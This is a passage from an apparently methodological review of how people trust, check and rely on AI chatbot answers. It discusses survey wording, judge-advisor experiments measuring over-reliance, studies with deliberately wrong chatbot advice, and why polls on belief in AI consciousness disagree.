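The 39% is an average over everyone Elon counted as a user, so it may not apply to Pew's smaller group, and multiplying it by Pew's 49% instead of the 65% (which lowers the 25% to 19%) could give too low a figure. If the extra users in the Elon poll mostly read search summaries, probably few of them feel dependent on a language model, and nearly everyone who does feel dependent would also be a user by Pew's definition. About 25% of adults would then still feel dependent, or about 51% of Pew's users (25 divided by 49). The percentage of all adults is therefore safer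 to publish, because counting people who hardly use AI as users changes it much less.

Reporters sometimes confuse percentages of all adults with percentages of chatbot users. In *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, ABC News (2026) wrote that 42% of adults who used chatbots used them to search for information. The 42% is Pew's figure for all adults, and the figure among chatbot users was 86%.

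Rainie and Anderson describe the 65% as a rise from 52% in early 2025, but the 52% included people who used language models less often. Only 27% used them at least several times a week. Weekly use in early 2025 must have been between 27% and 52%, so the increase in weekly use was probably larger than 13 points.

### Trusting the answers

Polls on trust in AI differ mainly in how they count the answer "some". In March 2026, interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) phoned 1,397 adults and asked how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI. 21% said "most" or "almost all" of the time. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports that 50% of people surveyed in November 2025 had "some" or "a lot" of trust in such information.

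In the Quinnipiac poll, another 49% chose "only some of the time", which the pollsters counted as distrust. Counting those people as trusting would raise the share who trust AI from 21% to 70%. In the NORC survey, 45% said "some" and 5% said "a lot", so counting only "a lot" would lower the share from 50% to 5%. The public may have held much the same views in both surveys, with many people thinking AI is sometimes right.

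These figures also shouldn't be read as reliance because many respondents don't use AI. In the NORC survey, 80% of daily users had at least some trust, compared with 20% of people who never used AI in their personal lives. Combining the groups who do use it gives about 68%, higher than the 50% for all adults.

Familiarity may build trust in AI, as NORC suggests, or trust may lead people to use AI in the first place. A single survey can't separate the two explanations. Pew Research Center found that 45% of people who don't use chatbots said distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a major reason, which gives some support to the second explanation.

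Trust seems to make people check AI's answers less. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who trusted AI more at work engaged with it less critically, after allowing for their knowledge of AI and several other factors. But a person's average level of trust is a poor guide to whether they will trust a particular answer. Someone who trusts AI "only some of the time" may be using it sensibly, accepting its recipes and rejecting its legal advice.

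### Saying whether you check

The best-known figure for unchecked use comes from the Melbourne and KPMG study, which drew on more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025. The summary by Gillespie and colleagues says that two in three employees rely on AI output without evaluating it. The question was how often they had done this at work:

| Answer | Share of employees who use AI |
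| --- | --- |
| Never | 34% |
| Rarely | 24% |
| Sometimes, often or very often | 42% |

The 66% therefore includes people who had rarely relied on AI output without evaluating it, perhaps only once. It is also a share only of employees who use AI. About 58% of employees used AI at work at least every few months. If the answers describe that group, 38% of all employees had relied on unevaluated output at least once, and 24% did so at least sometimes.

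In the same study, just over half said they checked the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always. This is consistent with the 66%, because someone who checks 95 answers out of 100 belongs in both groups. A company could accurately quote whichever figure helped it sell training or chatbots.

Other surveys use different words for checking and get different results. Rainie and Anderson report that 66% of language-model users cross-check answers against other kinds of sources, and 73% follow AI recommendations at least sometimes. F-Secure (2026), which sells security software, found that 30% of people regularly check chatbot answers and 36% rarely or never do. In a commercial survey described in National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, 17% of AI users said they always verify AI-generated information and about 12% rarely or never do.

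The last two surveys are weaker evidence because companies often commission polls to attract attention. But even in a perfect sample, questions using "always", "regularly" and "cross-check" would divide the same people differently. The threefold difference in the share of people who rarely or never check is harder to explain by wording alone, and may come from differences in who took part.

None of these questions shows whether people needed to check what the chatbot told them. Someone who always checks doses of medicine but never checks film suggestions might truthfully answer "sometimes", and so might someone who does the reverse. To measure uncritical reliance, a pollster has to ask what people used the chatbot's answers for.

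### Perceived and actual accuracy

Trusting a chatbot is a mistake only if the chatbot is less accurate than the person thinks. Ordinary polls can't show whether it is, because the pollster doesn't know which answers each respondent received or how many were right. Researchers can compare actual accuracy with what people believe by showing them answers of known accuracy.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the explanations to express more doubt where the model's internal confidence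 was lower.

Those experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so their measurements of overconfidence can't be applied to new models. If chatbots become more accurate and people don't revise their opinions, overestimation can turn into underestimation. Someone who thinks chatbots are right 85% of the time overestimates one that is right 75% of the time and underestimates one that is right 95% of the time.

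Even users who correctly estimate a chatbot's overall accuracy can check its answers poorly. In an invented example, two users each see 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and check any answer they think has less than a 50% chance of being right.

| | User P | User Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence in the 90 right answers | 90% | 97% |
| Average confidence in the 10 wrong answers | 90% | 27% |
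| Overall average | 90% | 90% |

Suppose two users, P and Q, both know that a chatbot is right 90% of the time. P is 90% confident in every answer and checks none of them, while Q is less than 50% confident in each wrong answer and checks every wrong answer. A poll question about how accurate chatbots are in general can't be used to distinguish P from Q.

Surveys can at least ask people whether they think they are like Q. In a poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, 56% of people who used AI at least monthly for health information were confident they could tell true information from false, according to ABC News. KFF suggests that this confidence may be why few people check what they read. The poll didn't test whether the confident people were better at spotting errors.

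### Why people are poor witnesses to their own checking

People easily forget whether they checked a chatbot's answers. Someone may ask thirty small questions in a day, glance at a website after two of them, and remember neither check a month later. When a pollster asks how often they check, they probably answer from a general idea of themselves as careful or trusting. F-Secure found that about nine in ten people consider checking to be fully or mostly their own responsibility, so a lot of them would like to think of themselves as careful. Embarrassment about not checking can also lead people to overstate how often they do it.

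Even reports of how often people use AI, which should be easier to remember, are only moderately stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same people twice, about four months apart, and their answers from the two surveys had a correlation of 0.66. Some of them had changed their habits, but some of the difference may come from people describing similar habits differently, since the share who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% while other polls showed growth.

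Words such as "often" make this worse, because people use them relative to their own habits. Suppose R asks a chatbot 200 questions a week and checks 40 of the answers, while S asks five and checks three. R may say "often" because 40 checks feels like a lot, while S may say "sometimes". R would then look more careful in the survey, despite leaving 160 answers unchecked each week compared with S's two.

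People also disagree about what counts as a check. Some would include reading the answer and finding it plausible, which does little to catch a well-worded error. In the survey that National Law Review describes, 72% of AI users turned to Google to check AI answers, and fewer than half looked at the sources the AI had cited. Google often puts an AI summary above its search results, so some of these people may be checking one AI answer against another and sincerely reporting that they verified it.

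The hardest problem is that people can't report errors they never noticed. Suppose a chatbot gives two people 100 answers each, five of them wrong. One person checks every answer and finds all five errors. The other checks nothing and learns of only one, when a shop the chatbot said was open turns out to be closed. Asked how accurate the chatbot is, the careful person will say 95% and the careless one 99%. If a pollster asks how many errors they have come across, the careful person will seem to have had the worse experience.

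Questions about harm also capture only the mistakes people noticed. Among US users, 23% recalled a significant mistake in 2025, and among employees who use AI, 56% told Gillespie and colleagues that it had led them to make mistakes at work. A campaign that taught people to check AI answers could raise both figures at first, because people would notice mistakes they would otherwise have missed.

Gillespie and colleagues found something similar among employees with training in AI. These employees were more likely than others to say they regularly engaged critically with AI (53% against 40%), but also more likely to admit to complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). The difference in admissions remained after allowing for how often people used AI. Training may make people overconfident, or the people who sign up for it may be more willing to use AI inappropriately. It may also teach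 people to recognise lapses that others would not think to report. The survey can't show which explanation is right, so employers can't conclude from it that training makes employees less careful.

### What only self-reports can cover

Despite these problems, surveys cover more of what people do than any other method. Logs from one company miss people who use another company's chatbot, and they don't show what users do after the conversation ends. Experiments can measure reliance precisely, but only on tasks the researcher chose. A survey can include people who never use chatbots, and it can cover uses as different as cooking, tax returns and family arguments. It is also the only practical way to learn whether people feel too dependent.

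Self-reports can be consistent when the questions are specific. Quinnipiac University used live telephone interviewers in March 2026, and Pew Research Center surveyed its mostly online panel in February. Both found that 20% of adults had used AI for medical advice. For companionship, Quinnipiac found 5% and Pew 4%. KFF (2026) reported 32% for health, but it had asked about "information and advice", which includes looking up a symptom. People seem able to say whether they have used a chatbot for a particular purpose, even if they can't say how often they check its answers.

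Questions about the last chatbot answer a person acted on are specific in the same way. Besides asking whether the person checked the answer, the pollster could ask what it was about and what would have happened if it had been wrong. Other people could then judge from these descriptions whether the answer needed checking, without knowing whether the person had checked it.

Suppose 1,000 users each describe the last chatbot answer they acted on. If 300 of those answers needed checking and users didn't check 120 of them, then 12% of users relied uncritically on their last answer, and 40% of the answers that needed checking went unchecked. The share of users who rely uncritically at least once a month would be higher than 12%, perhaps much higher, because the survey covers only one answer per user and a heavy user may act on hundreds in a month.

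## Testing reliance with tasks that have known answers

Researchers can count errors that people don't notice, and so can't report, by asking questions with known answers. In the usual experiment, participants answer a question, see a chatbot's answer and decide whether to change their own. Taking the chatbot's advice is often sensible, sometimes even when it turns out to be wrong, so switching to a wrong answer doesn't by itself show uncritical reliance.

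### First answer, advice, final answer

Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the design, called the judge-advisor framework, comes from research on how people take advice from each other. Suppose the question is whether Colombia or Germany has more people. A participant first answers alone and chooses Colombia. The screen then shows the advisor's answer, Germany, and the participant either switches or keeps their original answer.

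Without the first answer, the researcher couldn't distinguish someone who took the advice from someone who already knew that Germany is larger. For the same reason, questions on which the participant and the adviser agree can't be used to measure reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore calculate the switch rate from disagreements only. A participant who disagrees with the adviser on eight questions and switches on six has a switch rate of 75%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance similarly, as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's.

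Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which had participants answer on their own first. But outside the laboratory, people often ask a chatbot before they have an answer of their own. Committing to an answer may make participants think harder or defend it more stubbornly than they otherwise would.

When answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

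weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that Colombia has 30 million people, sees the advice "50 million" and settles on 45 million, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and it can be extreme when the two are close. Someone who starts at 49 million, sees 50 million and ends at 52 million gets a weight of 3. Researchers should decide in advance how to treat such cases.

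### Why the switch rate is not enough

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The switch rate does not separate the two. In an invented example, two participants, V and W, each disagree with an adviser on 20 two-option questions. The adviser is right on ten of them, and the participant is right on the other ten.

| | Switches to the advice | Keeps the first answer |
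| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice right, first answer wrong | Good switch: V 9, W 5 | Under-reliance: V 1, W 5 |
| Advice wrong, first answer right | Over-reliance: V 1, W 5 | Good refusal: V 9, W 5 |

Both have a switch rate of 50%. But V can tell good advice from bad and ends up right on 18 of the 20 questions, while W does no better than chance at telling them apart and ends up right on ten.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore reports two rates, one for each row of the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that people switch to (90% for V and 50% for W), and relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that they resist (also 90% for V and 50% for W). Someone who always switches would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

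Researchers calculate over-reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of the studies they reviewed looked only at whether the final answer matched wrong advice. By that rule, a participant who wrongly chose Colombia and then saw the adviser choose it too would count as over-relying, even though the advice didn't change their answer.

### The country-population task

In the forty-question population task by Colombatto and colleagues, the advice labelled as ChatGPT's actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment. This let the researchers control the advice's format and accuracy. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%).

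The advice conflicted with the first answer on 38.6% of questions, and participants switched on 58.3% of those. Their accuracy then rose to only 63.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Since each question had two options, exactly one side was right in every disagreement, so these percentages are enough to reconstruct approximately what happened in 10,000 questions:

| | Switched | Kept first answer | Total |
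| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice right, first answer wrong | 1,143 | 775 | 1,918 |
| Advice wrong, first answer right | 1,105 | 834 | 1,939 |

Participants accepted about 60% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. The over-reliance rate is 57% by this count. It would be about 78% if it also included questions that both the participant and the adviser got wrong, assuming that nobody changed an answer the adviser agreed with.

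Participants had good reason to switch, so the 57% doesn't necessarily show gullibility. Suppose someone thinks that ChatGPT gets 90% of such questions right, knows that their own answers are right 63% of the time, and assumes the two sets of errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that ChatGPT is right is 0.9 × 0.37 / (0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.63), or 84%, so that person should switch every time. By this standard, participants switched too rarely, since they kept their own answer in 42% of disagreements.

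They also had little chance to discover how poor the advice was, because nobody told them the right answers. The switch rate was 57% in the first 20 questions and 60% in the last 20. People who happened to receive more accurate advice did not take it noticeably more often.

The 58% is an average over people who varied widely in how readily they took advice. Each half of the task contained about eight disagreements per person. If everyone had been equally likely to switch, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points between participants, compared with about 50 if each person had either always or never switched. The actual standard deviations were 37 and 39 points.

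### Whether seeing a mind predicts taking advice

The study by Colombatto and colleagues suggests that, at least for factual questions, researchers can't estimate people's reliance on chatbots from their answers to a question about consciousness.

| Relation | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Consciousness rating and trust in ChatGPT's advice in general | +0.25 |
| Consciousness rating and trust in its advice on this task | +0.11 |
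| Consciousness rating and taking its advice | −0.10 |
| Trust in its advice in general and taking its advice | +0.41 |

The correlation of −0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in advice-taking. The researchers' Bayesian analysis was inconclusive about whether the true correlation was negative or zero, but it gave strong evidence against a positive one.

The positive correlation with stated trust may partly reflect how people use rating scales. A participant who tends to choose high numbers will rate ChatGPT highly on both consciousness and trust, but that habit doesn't affect whether they switch their answer from Colombia to Germany.

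People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, but those who attributed more capacity for experience to it took its advice less often. Among people who attributed almost no experience to it, an intelligence rating 25 points higher was associated with a switch rate about 8 points higher. The evidence for this link is strong, but 8 points is small compared with the differences between participants, so an intelligence rating would be a poor predictor of what any one person does.

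People who more often used companion apps and similar social AI rated ChatGPT as more conscious but took its advice less. If a survey found that many companion-app users attribute minds to chatbots, readers might therefore wrongly conclude that these users accept factual answers more readily than other people do.

The researchers measured people's belief in a chatbot's consciousness but did not change it, so these results don't show that the belief makes people more cautious. The result may also differ for other kinds of advice. A user who thinks a chatbot understands heartbreak has no reason to trust it more on the population of Colombia, but may well trust it more about a divorce. Colombatto and colleagues make a similar point about relationships and mental health.

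### Planted wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three studies, 121 people solved seven such problems alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others.

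| | Accuracy | Opened the chatbot | Followed its answer after opening it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 45.8% | – | – |
| Chatbot gives right answers | 71.0% | 54.4% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot gives wrong answers | 31.5% | 52.8% | 79.8% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where they work, describes it as uncritically accepting an AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning, and calls the results "unambiguous". Accuracy clearly fell, but the 79.8% is harder to interpret. Participants did not give a first answer, and the planted error was the one people tend to make anyway, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have said 10 cents without it.

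The accuracy figures give a better idea of the harm. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all problems, although participants opened it for only 52.8% of them. If having the chatbot available made no difference unless they opened it, the whole loss came from the problems where they did. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 shows that the chatbot caused about 27 additional wrong answers for every 100 times someone consulted it when it was wrong. The same calculation for right answers gives a gain of about 46 points.

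Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% versus 65%), even though about half of its output was wrong. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, so stated trust gave some indication of uncritical reliance in this experiment.

In the second study, about a third of the participants (170 of 485) used the chatbot once or never, and whether it was right made no detectable difference to their accuracy. An average over all participants hides this group.

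The third study tested whether people would be more careful if they had money at stake. Some participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. Because these participants got payment and feedback together, the study cannot separate the two effects.

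Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, looked at feedback more closely. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been very unsure about.

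| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who switched in the fifth |
| --- | --- |
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Students who had seen the model fail four times out of four knew it was unreliable. They rated how often it had said incorrect things at an average of 5.6 out of 7. Still, 61% of them switched answers after its fifth piece of advice. People who are guessing often change their minds anyway, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the model's arguments account for about 21 percentage points. The fifth piece of advice was also correct for about half of the students, regardless of the model's record, so many of those who switched were right to do so.

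Feedback made a large difference across the four experiments. When people learned the right answers, a helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to prefer the helpful model. Daily life often lacks such feedback. A person who follows a chatbot's career advice may wait years to learn whether it was good, and even then cannot know how the alternative would have turned out.

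Most of these experiments force people to choose an answer, which hides another effect of advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer any of six questions. In one study of 310 US participants, a randomly chosen group could also consult an AI. The paper reports that AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid for accuracy. Someone who goes from "I don't know" to a confident error has relied on the chatbot, but the switch rate would not count this case because the person had no first answer to abandon.

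### Advice without a right answer

People often ask chatbots questions whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong. Researchers can still measure how much the advice changes what people think or do, but they can't calculate over-reliance.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of the control group.

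The 16-point gap is more informative than the 75.6%, since the control figure suggests that many people will say they followed whatever suggestions came up. But both figures are self-reported. Participants may have wanted to seem cooperative, and some may have counted things they were going to do anyway.

The researchers were concerned that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, more than 60% of the time in both cases. This would clearly show poor judgement only if the high-stakes advice was often bad. The study included a filter for harmful replies, and only 0.09% of what the model wrote was potentially harmful, so following most of the advice may have been reasonable.

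Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied everyday moral choices. In one of them, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who would pay $300. The first study had 189 UK participants, who answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a human with a doctorate in philosophy made no detectable difference, although participants rated the human as more trustworthy.

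In the second study, 490 people answered a moral dilemma before and after a chatbot gave them advice on it. Some of them had earlier received absurd advice from the chatbot, such as doing daily interpretive dance to help a struggling team. They rated the chatbot as much less trustworthy than people who had received good advice did, but its moral advice changed their answers just as much.

The third study, with 663 people, tested whether giving reasons for advice changed its effect. All participants received advice to sell the laptop for more money, or similar selfish advice about another dilemma. Advice without reasons moved their answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Advice with sensible reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Advice with ridiculous reasons, such as the laptop becoming sentient and feeling underappreciated,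 moved answers about 7 points away from the selfish option.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, without weighing the reasons, but that may be too harsh. Everyone can see why $300 is better than $200, so participants who got the plain advice could have supplied the reason themselves. The shift was also modest, since the average answer after the plain or well-argued advice was still on the generous side of the scale.

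### Watching people check

Experiments often prevent participants from checking answers against other sources, the behaviour that matters most for uncritical reliance. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use Google or textbooks, which kept the task fair. Such a study measures how well people judge an answer by reading it, not how often they would look it up.

Researchers can measure how often people check chatbots' answers by observing them use chatbots for their own purposes. Many chatbots cite web pages, and a company can record how often users open them. This avoids the errors in polls that arise when people misremember or exaggerate how often they check. But users may open a page without reading it, and those who don't open one may have checked another way, such as by phoning a pharmacist, or already known the answer.

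The overall rate of opening sources has the same weakness as the switch rate. Suppose two groups of users each receive 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and open a source for 60 of the 1,000. In the first group, 10 of those 60 answers are wrong, so users checked 20% of the wrong answers and about 5% of the right ones. In the second group, only 3 of the 60 are wrong, so users checked 6% of both. Only the first group checked wrong answers more often than right ones. To detect this difference, the company would have to grade a sample of the answers as well as count clicks. It should report the results separately for medical, legal and trivial questions.

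### From the laboratory to daily life

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate from a chatbot they use every day. It was wrong 38% of the time in the population task and about half the time in Shaw and Nave's. A rate of over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept, so to estimate how often people act on errors, we also need to know how common errors are. If a chatbot is wrong half the time and people accept 80% of its errors, they accept 40 errors in every 100 answers they consult. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they would accept only 2 errors per 100 answers even if they accepted every answer.

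Frequent errors in an experiment can also make people more alert than they would be at home. After a hundred good answers in a row, a user may stop checking and accept nearly every mistake that follows. Experiments could therefore overestimate how many errors people act on but underestimate the share of errors they accept.

The stakes differ too, since a participant who gets the population of Colombia wrong loses nothing, and one paid a fixed amount has a reason to finish quickly. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people rely on AI less blindly when mistakes matter, such as when an email to their boss might sound unprofessional, than when judging the mood of a tweet. They also found that 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, and that about a third simulated the AI. A nurse who uses the same medical chatbot every day could be much better than these participants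 at noticing its errors, or much more used to trusting it.

Samples of students or Prolific users are still useful for comparing conditions, such as feedback and no feedback, but the share of participants who switched in Jones and colleagues' experiment (61%) is not an estimate for any wider population.

### When not checking is reasonable

Checking an answer is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the time or money it takes. The expected loss is the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by the loss from acting on a wrong answer. The figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that a check catches every error.

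| Answer | Chance of error | Cost of acting on an error | Expected loss without a check | Cost of checking | Check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A film for tonight | 20% | $5 | $1 | $3 | No |
| A shop's opening hours | 5% | $10 | $0.50 | $0.50 | Either |
| Citations for a court brief | 2% | $5,000 | $100 | $30 | Yes |
| A child's dose of medicine | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 | $1 | Yes |

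The answer about the film is the most likely to be wrong, but it is the only one that clearly doesn't need checking. The answer about the dose most needs checking, even though it is the least likely to be wrong. A researcher who counted unchecked errors would find many more about films than about medicine, but only the medical ones would be cases of uncritical reliance.

The benefit of a check is the expected loss from errors multiplied by the share of errors it catches. Rereading the chatbot's answer takes almost no time but may catch very little. The expected loss should include harm to other people, such as the lawyer's client, even though a user in a hurry may leave it out.

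As chatbots improve, it becomes reasonable to accept more of their answers without checking. For the court brief, checking stops being worthwhile when the chance of a false citation falls below $30/$5,000, or 0.6%. For the dose, the chance of an error would have to fall below one in 100,000. Users can also judge how likely an error is from the answer itself. If the dose is ten times higher than last time, a parent should think the chance of an error is much higher than 0.5%.

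The same calculation applies to the experiments. In Shaw and Nave's third study, a right answer earned 20 cents, leaving aside the lottery. Suppose a participant could check the chatbot's answer by working on the problem for a minute, and values that minute at 20 cents. Even if the participant knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time, checking would gain only 10 cents on average, so accepting the answer would be lazy but not irrational. If a right answer earned $10, checking would gain $1 on average even with an error rate of 10%, which would make it worthwhile. Accepting wrong answers without a minute's thought would then be much better evidence of uncritical reliance.

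## Reconciling the published estimates

Two polls can report very different shares of believers without contradicting each other. To find out whether they really disagree, a reader can write down the same seven things about each:

1. **Object:** which AI the question was about, such as ChatGPT or any AI that exists.
2. **Word:** "conscious", "sentient" or something else, with the definition if there was one.
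3. **Answer options:** what people could choose, and whether "not sure" was among them.
4. **Cut-off:** which answers made someone a believer.
5. **Sample:** where the respondents came from and whom the researchers excluded.
6. **Denominator:** the group that the percentage is a share of.
7. **Date:** when people answered.

To reconcile two polls, a reader can look for studies that measured how much each difference in method changes the result, ideally by trying both methods on the same people, and adjust one poll's figure by that amount. For some differences no such study exists. The gap that remains after the adjustments comes from those differences, from chance or from a real difference of opinion, and nobody can say how much comes from each.

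### Three polls from 2025

Some often-repeated figures come from outside the academic surveys. *How the World Lives with AI*, published by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), summarizes a year of CIP's Global Dialogues surveys, which reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. It states that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. The closest detailed result in the article is that 36.3% have felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious".

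The 36% figure comes from an item that combines two experiences, feeling understood by an AI and thinking that it seemed conscious. The total would be 36% even if only 8% had thought the AI seemed conscious and the other 28% had only felt understood. People can feel understood by something they don't think has a mind, such as a horoscope. The item also counts anyone who has ever had either experience, however briefly.

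CIP calls its sample representative of the globe, but 67% of the people in it use AI for emotional support at least monthly. Pew Research Center found that only 49% of US adults use chatbots for any purpose. The Global Dialogues respondents therefore probably use AI much more than most people in their countries. A worldwide survey's results also depend on translation. The French noun *conscience*, for example, means both consciousness and a sense of right and wrong, so someone who only thinks a chatbot behaves well could answer yes when asked whether it has *conscience*.

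The most quoted figure for young people comes from a survey by EduBirdie, a company that writes papers for students. Futurism reported that a quarter of the survey's 2,000 Generation Z respondents believed AI was "already conscious" and that another 52% expected it to become conscious. The respondents were aged 18 to 27, according to DESIblitz.

The 25% figure is weak evidence about that generation. EduBirdie benefits from a surprising result, and readers can't treat the figure as a share of young people without knowing how it found its respondents. One way to check an unfamiliar poll is to compare it with a better poll on a similar question. In EduBirdie's survey, 26% used AI as a friend, while Pew found that 4% of US adults used chatbots for companionship. Younger people may well do this more, and the questions differed, but a sixfold gap suggests that the sample was also unusual.

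EduBirdie's survey also recorded less uncertainty. Besides the 25% and the 52%, at most 23% of respondents can have answered "never" or "not sure", whereas "not sure" alone got 38% in the AIMS survey of late 2024. Careless answers could explain the rest of the difference. In Pew's opt-in survey, 12% of young adults claimed to have a submarine licence. If the same share of EduBirdie's respondents chose "already conscious" without meaning it, the figure among everyone else would be about 15%.

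In April 2025, YouGov asked 3,516 US adults how likely it was that some AI systems would eventually develop consciousness (*How likely do you think it is that some artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2025). Someone who is certain that no AI is conscious yet, but expects one to be by 2100, could choose the highest answer, so the poll can't be compared with estimates of how many people think AI is conscious now.

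### Eight estimates side by side

| Survey | Share | AI in the question | Mental state | Who counts | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIMS, November 2026 | 17% | Any that exists | Sentient, defined | Said yes; could say "not sure" | 1,344 US adults, opt-in panels |
| AIMS supplement, 2023 | 10% | ChatGPT | Sentient, defined | Said yes; could say "not sure" | 1,099 US adults, opt-in panels |
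| AIMS questions on Prolific, late 2024 | 11% | Any that exists | Sentient, defined | Said yes; could say "not sure" | 1,510 US adults |
| ChatGPT rating study, 2023 | 67% | ChatGPT | Conscious experience | Rated it above the lowest point | 300 US residents |
| ChatGPT rating study, 2024 | 57% | ChatGPT | Conscious experience | Rated it above 1 out of 100 | 410 US adults, Prolific |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | 1% to 29% | AI systems in general | Subjective experience, defined | Put the chance above 50% | 825 US adults |
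| Global Dialogues, 2025 | 36% | An AI | Understood their emotions or seemed conscious | Had ever felt this | Over 6,000 people, 70 countries |
| EduBirdie, 2025 | 25% | AI in general | Conscious | Chose "already conscious" | 2,000 people aged 18 to 27 |

The range for Dreksler and colleagues comes from calculations based on their published averages.

All three figures above 30% include people who only think an AI might be conscious or sentient, or who once had the impression that one was. In surveys that counted only people who said an AI is conscious or sentient, the share was 10% to 25%, and the 25% figure is the least reliable. Much of the remaining spread could come from differences in whether the question named ChatGPT and which panel the respondents belonged to.

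### Working through 17% against 57%

The 17% from AIMS and the 57% from the 2024 ChatGPT study both use all the respondents the researchers kept as the denominator, but they differ on every other point in the list.

The difference in survey dates probably matters least, because the AIMS share was also 17% in late 2024, a few months after the ChatGPT study. We can therefore use the answers from that wave in place of those from 2026. In that wave, 45% said no and 38% were not sure.

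Counting everyone who was unsure as someone who would have chosen a rating above the minimum raises the 17% to 55%. The cut-off would then seem to explain 38 of the 40 points, but two of the other differences have also been measured, and both work in the opposite direction.

In the 2023 supplement, the share of people who said no was 10 percentage points higher for ChatGPT than for AI in general. Pauketat and colleagues found that in late 2024 the share who said no was 19 points higher on Prolific, where the ChatGPT study recruited its participants, than on the usual AIMS panels.

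| Step | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIMS, people who said yes | | 17% |
| Add people who were not sure | +38 | 55% |
| Ask about ChatGPT instead of any AI | −10 | 45% |
| Ask Prolific users instead of the usual panels | −19 | 26% |
| Not accounted for | +31 | 57% |

Adding and subtracting like this assumes the differences don't affect each other. If each difference instead removes the same proportion of the people who did not say no, the result before the last step is 30%, which leaves 27 points. Either way, most of the 40-point gap closes at the second step and then opens again.

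A person who would tick "no" on a form with three options might still put a slider at 3 or 10. The published averages imply that between 7% and 44% of participants in the ChatGPT study gave ratings from 2 to 25, so the difference in answer format could explain anywhere from a quarter of the remaining gap to all of it. Counting those ratings in the raw data would narrow the range.

Wording probably explains part of the gap too. The AIMS definition of sentience emphasises feelings, and the same participants rated ChatGPT lower for feelings than for conscious experience. But the difference between those two average ratings can't be converted into percentage points here. Chance could account for about six points in either direction.

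A reader can also apply a stricter cut-off to the ChatGPT study by counting only the participants who rated ChatGPT above 50. Between 4% and 35% did so. That range includes both 17% and the 10% who said that ChatGPT was sentient in 2023. The two surveys may therefore agree about how many people think a conscious AI probably exists.

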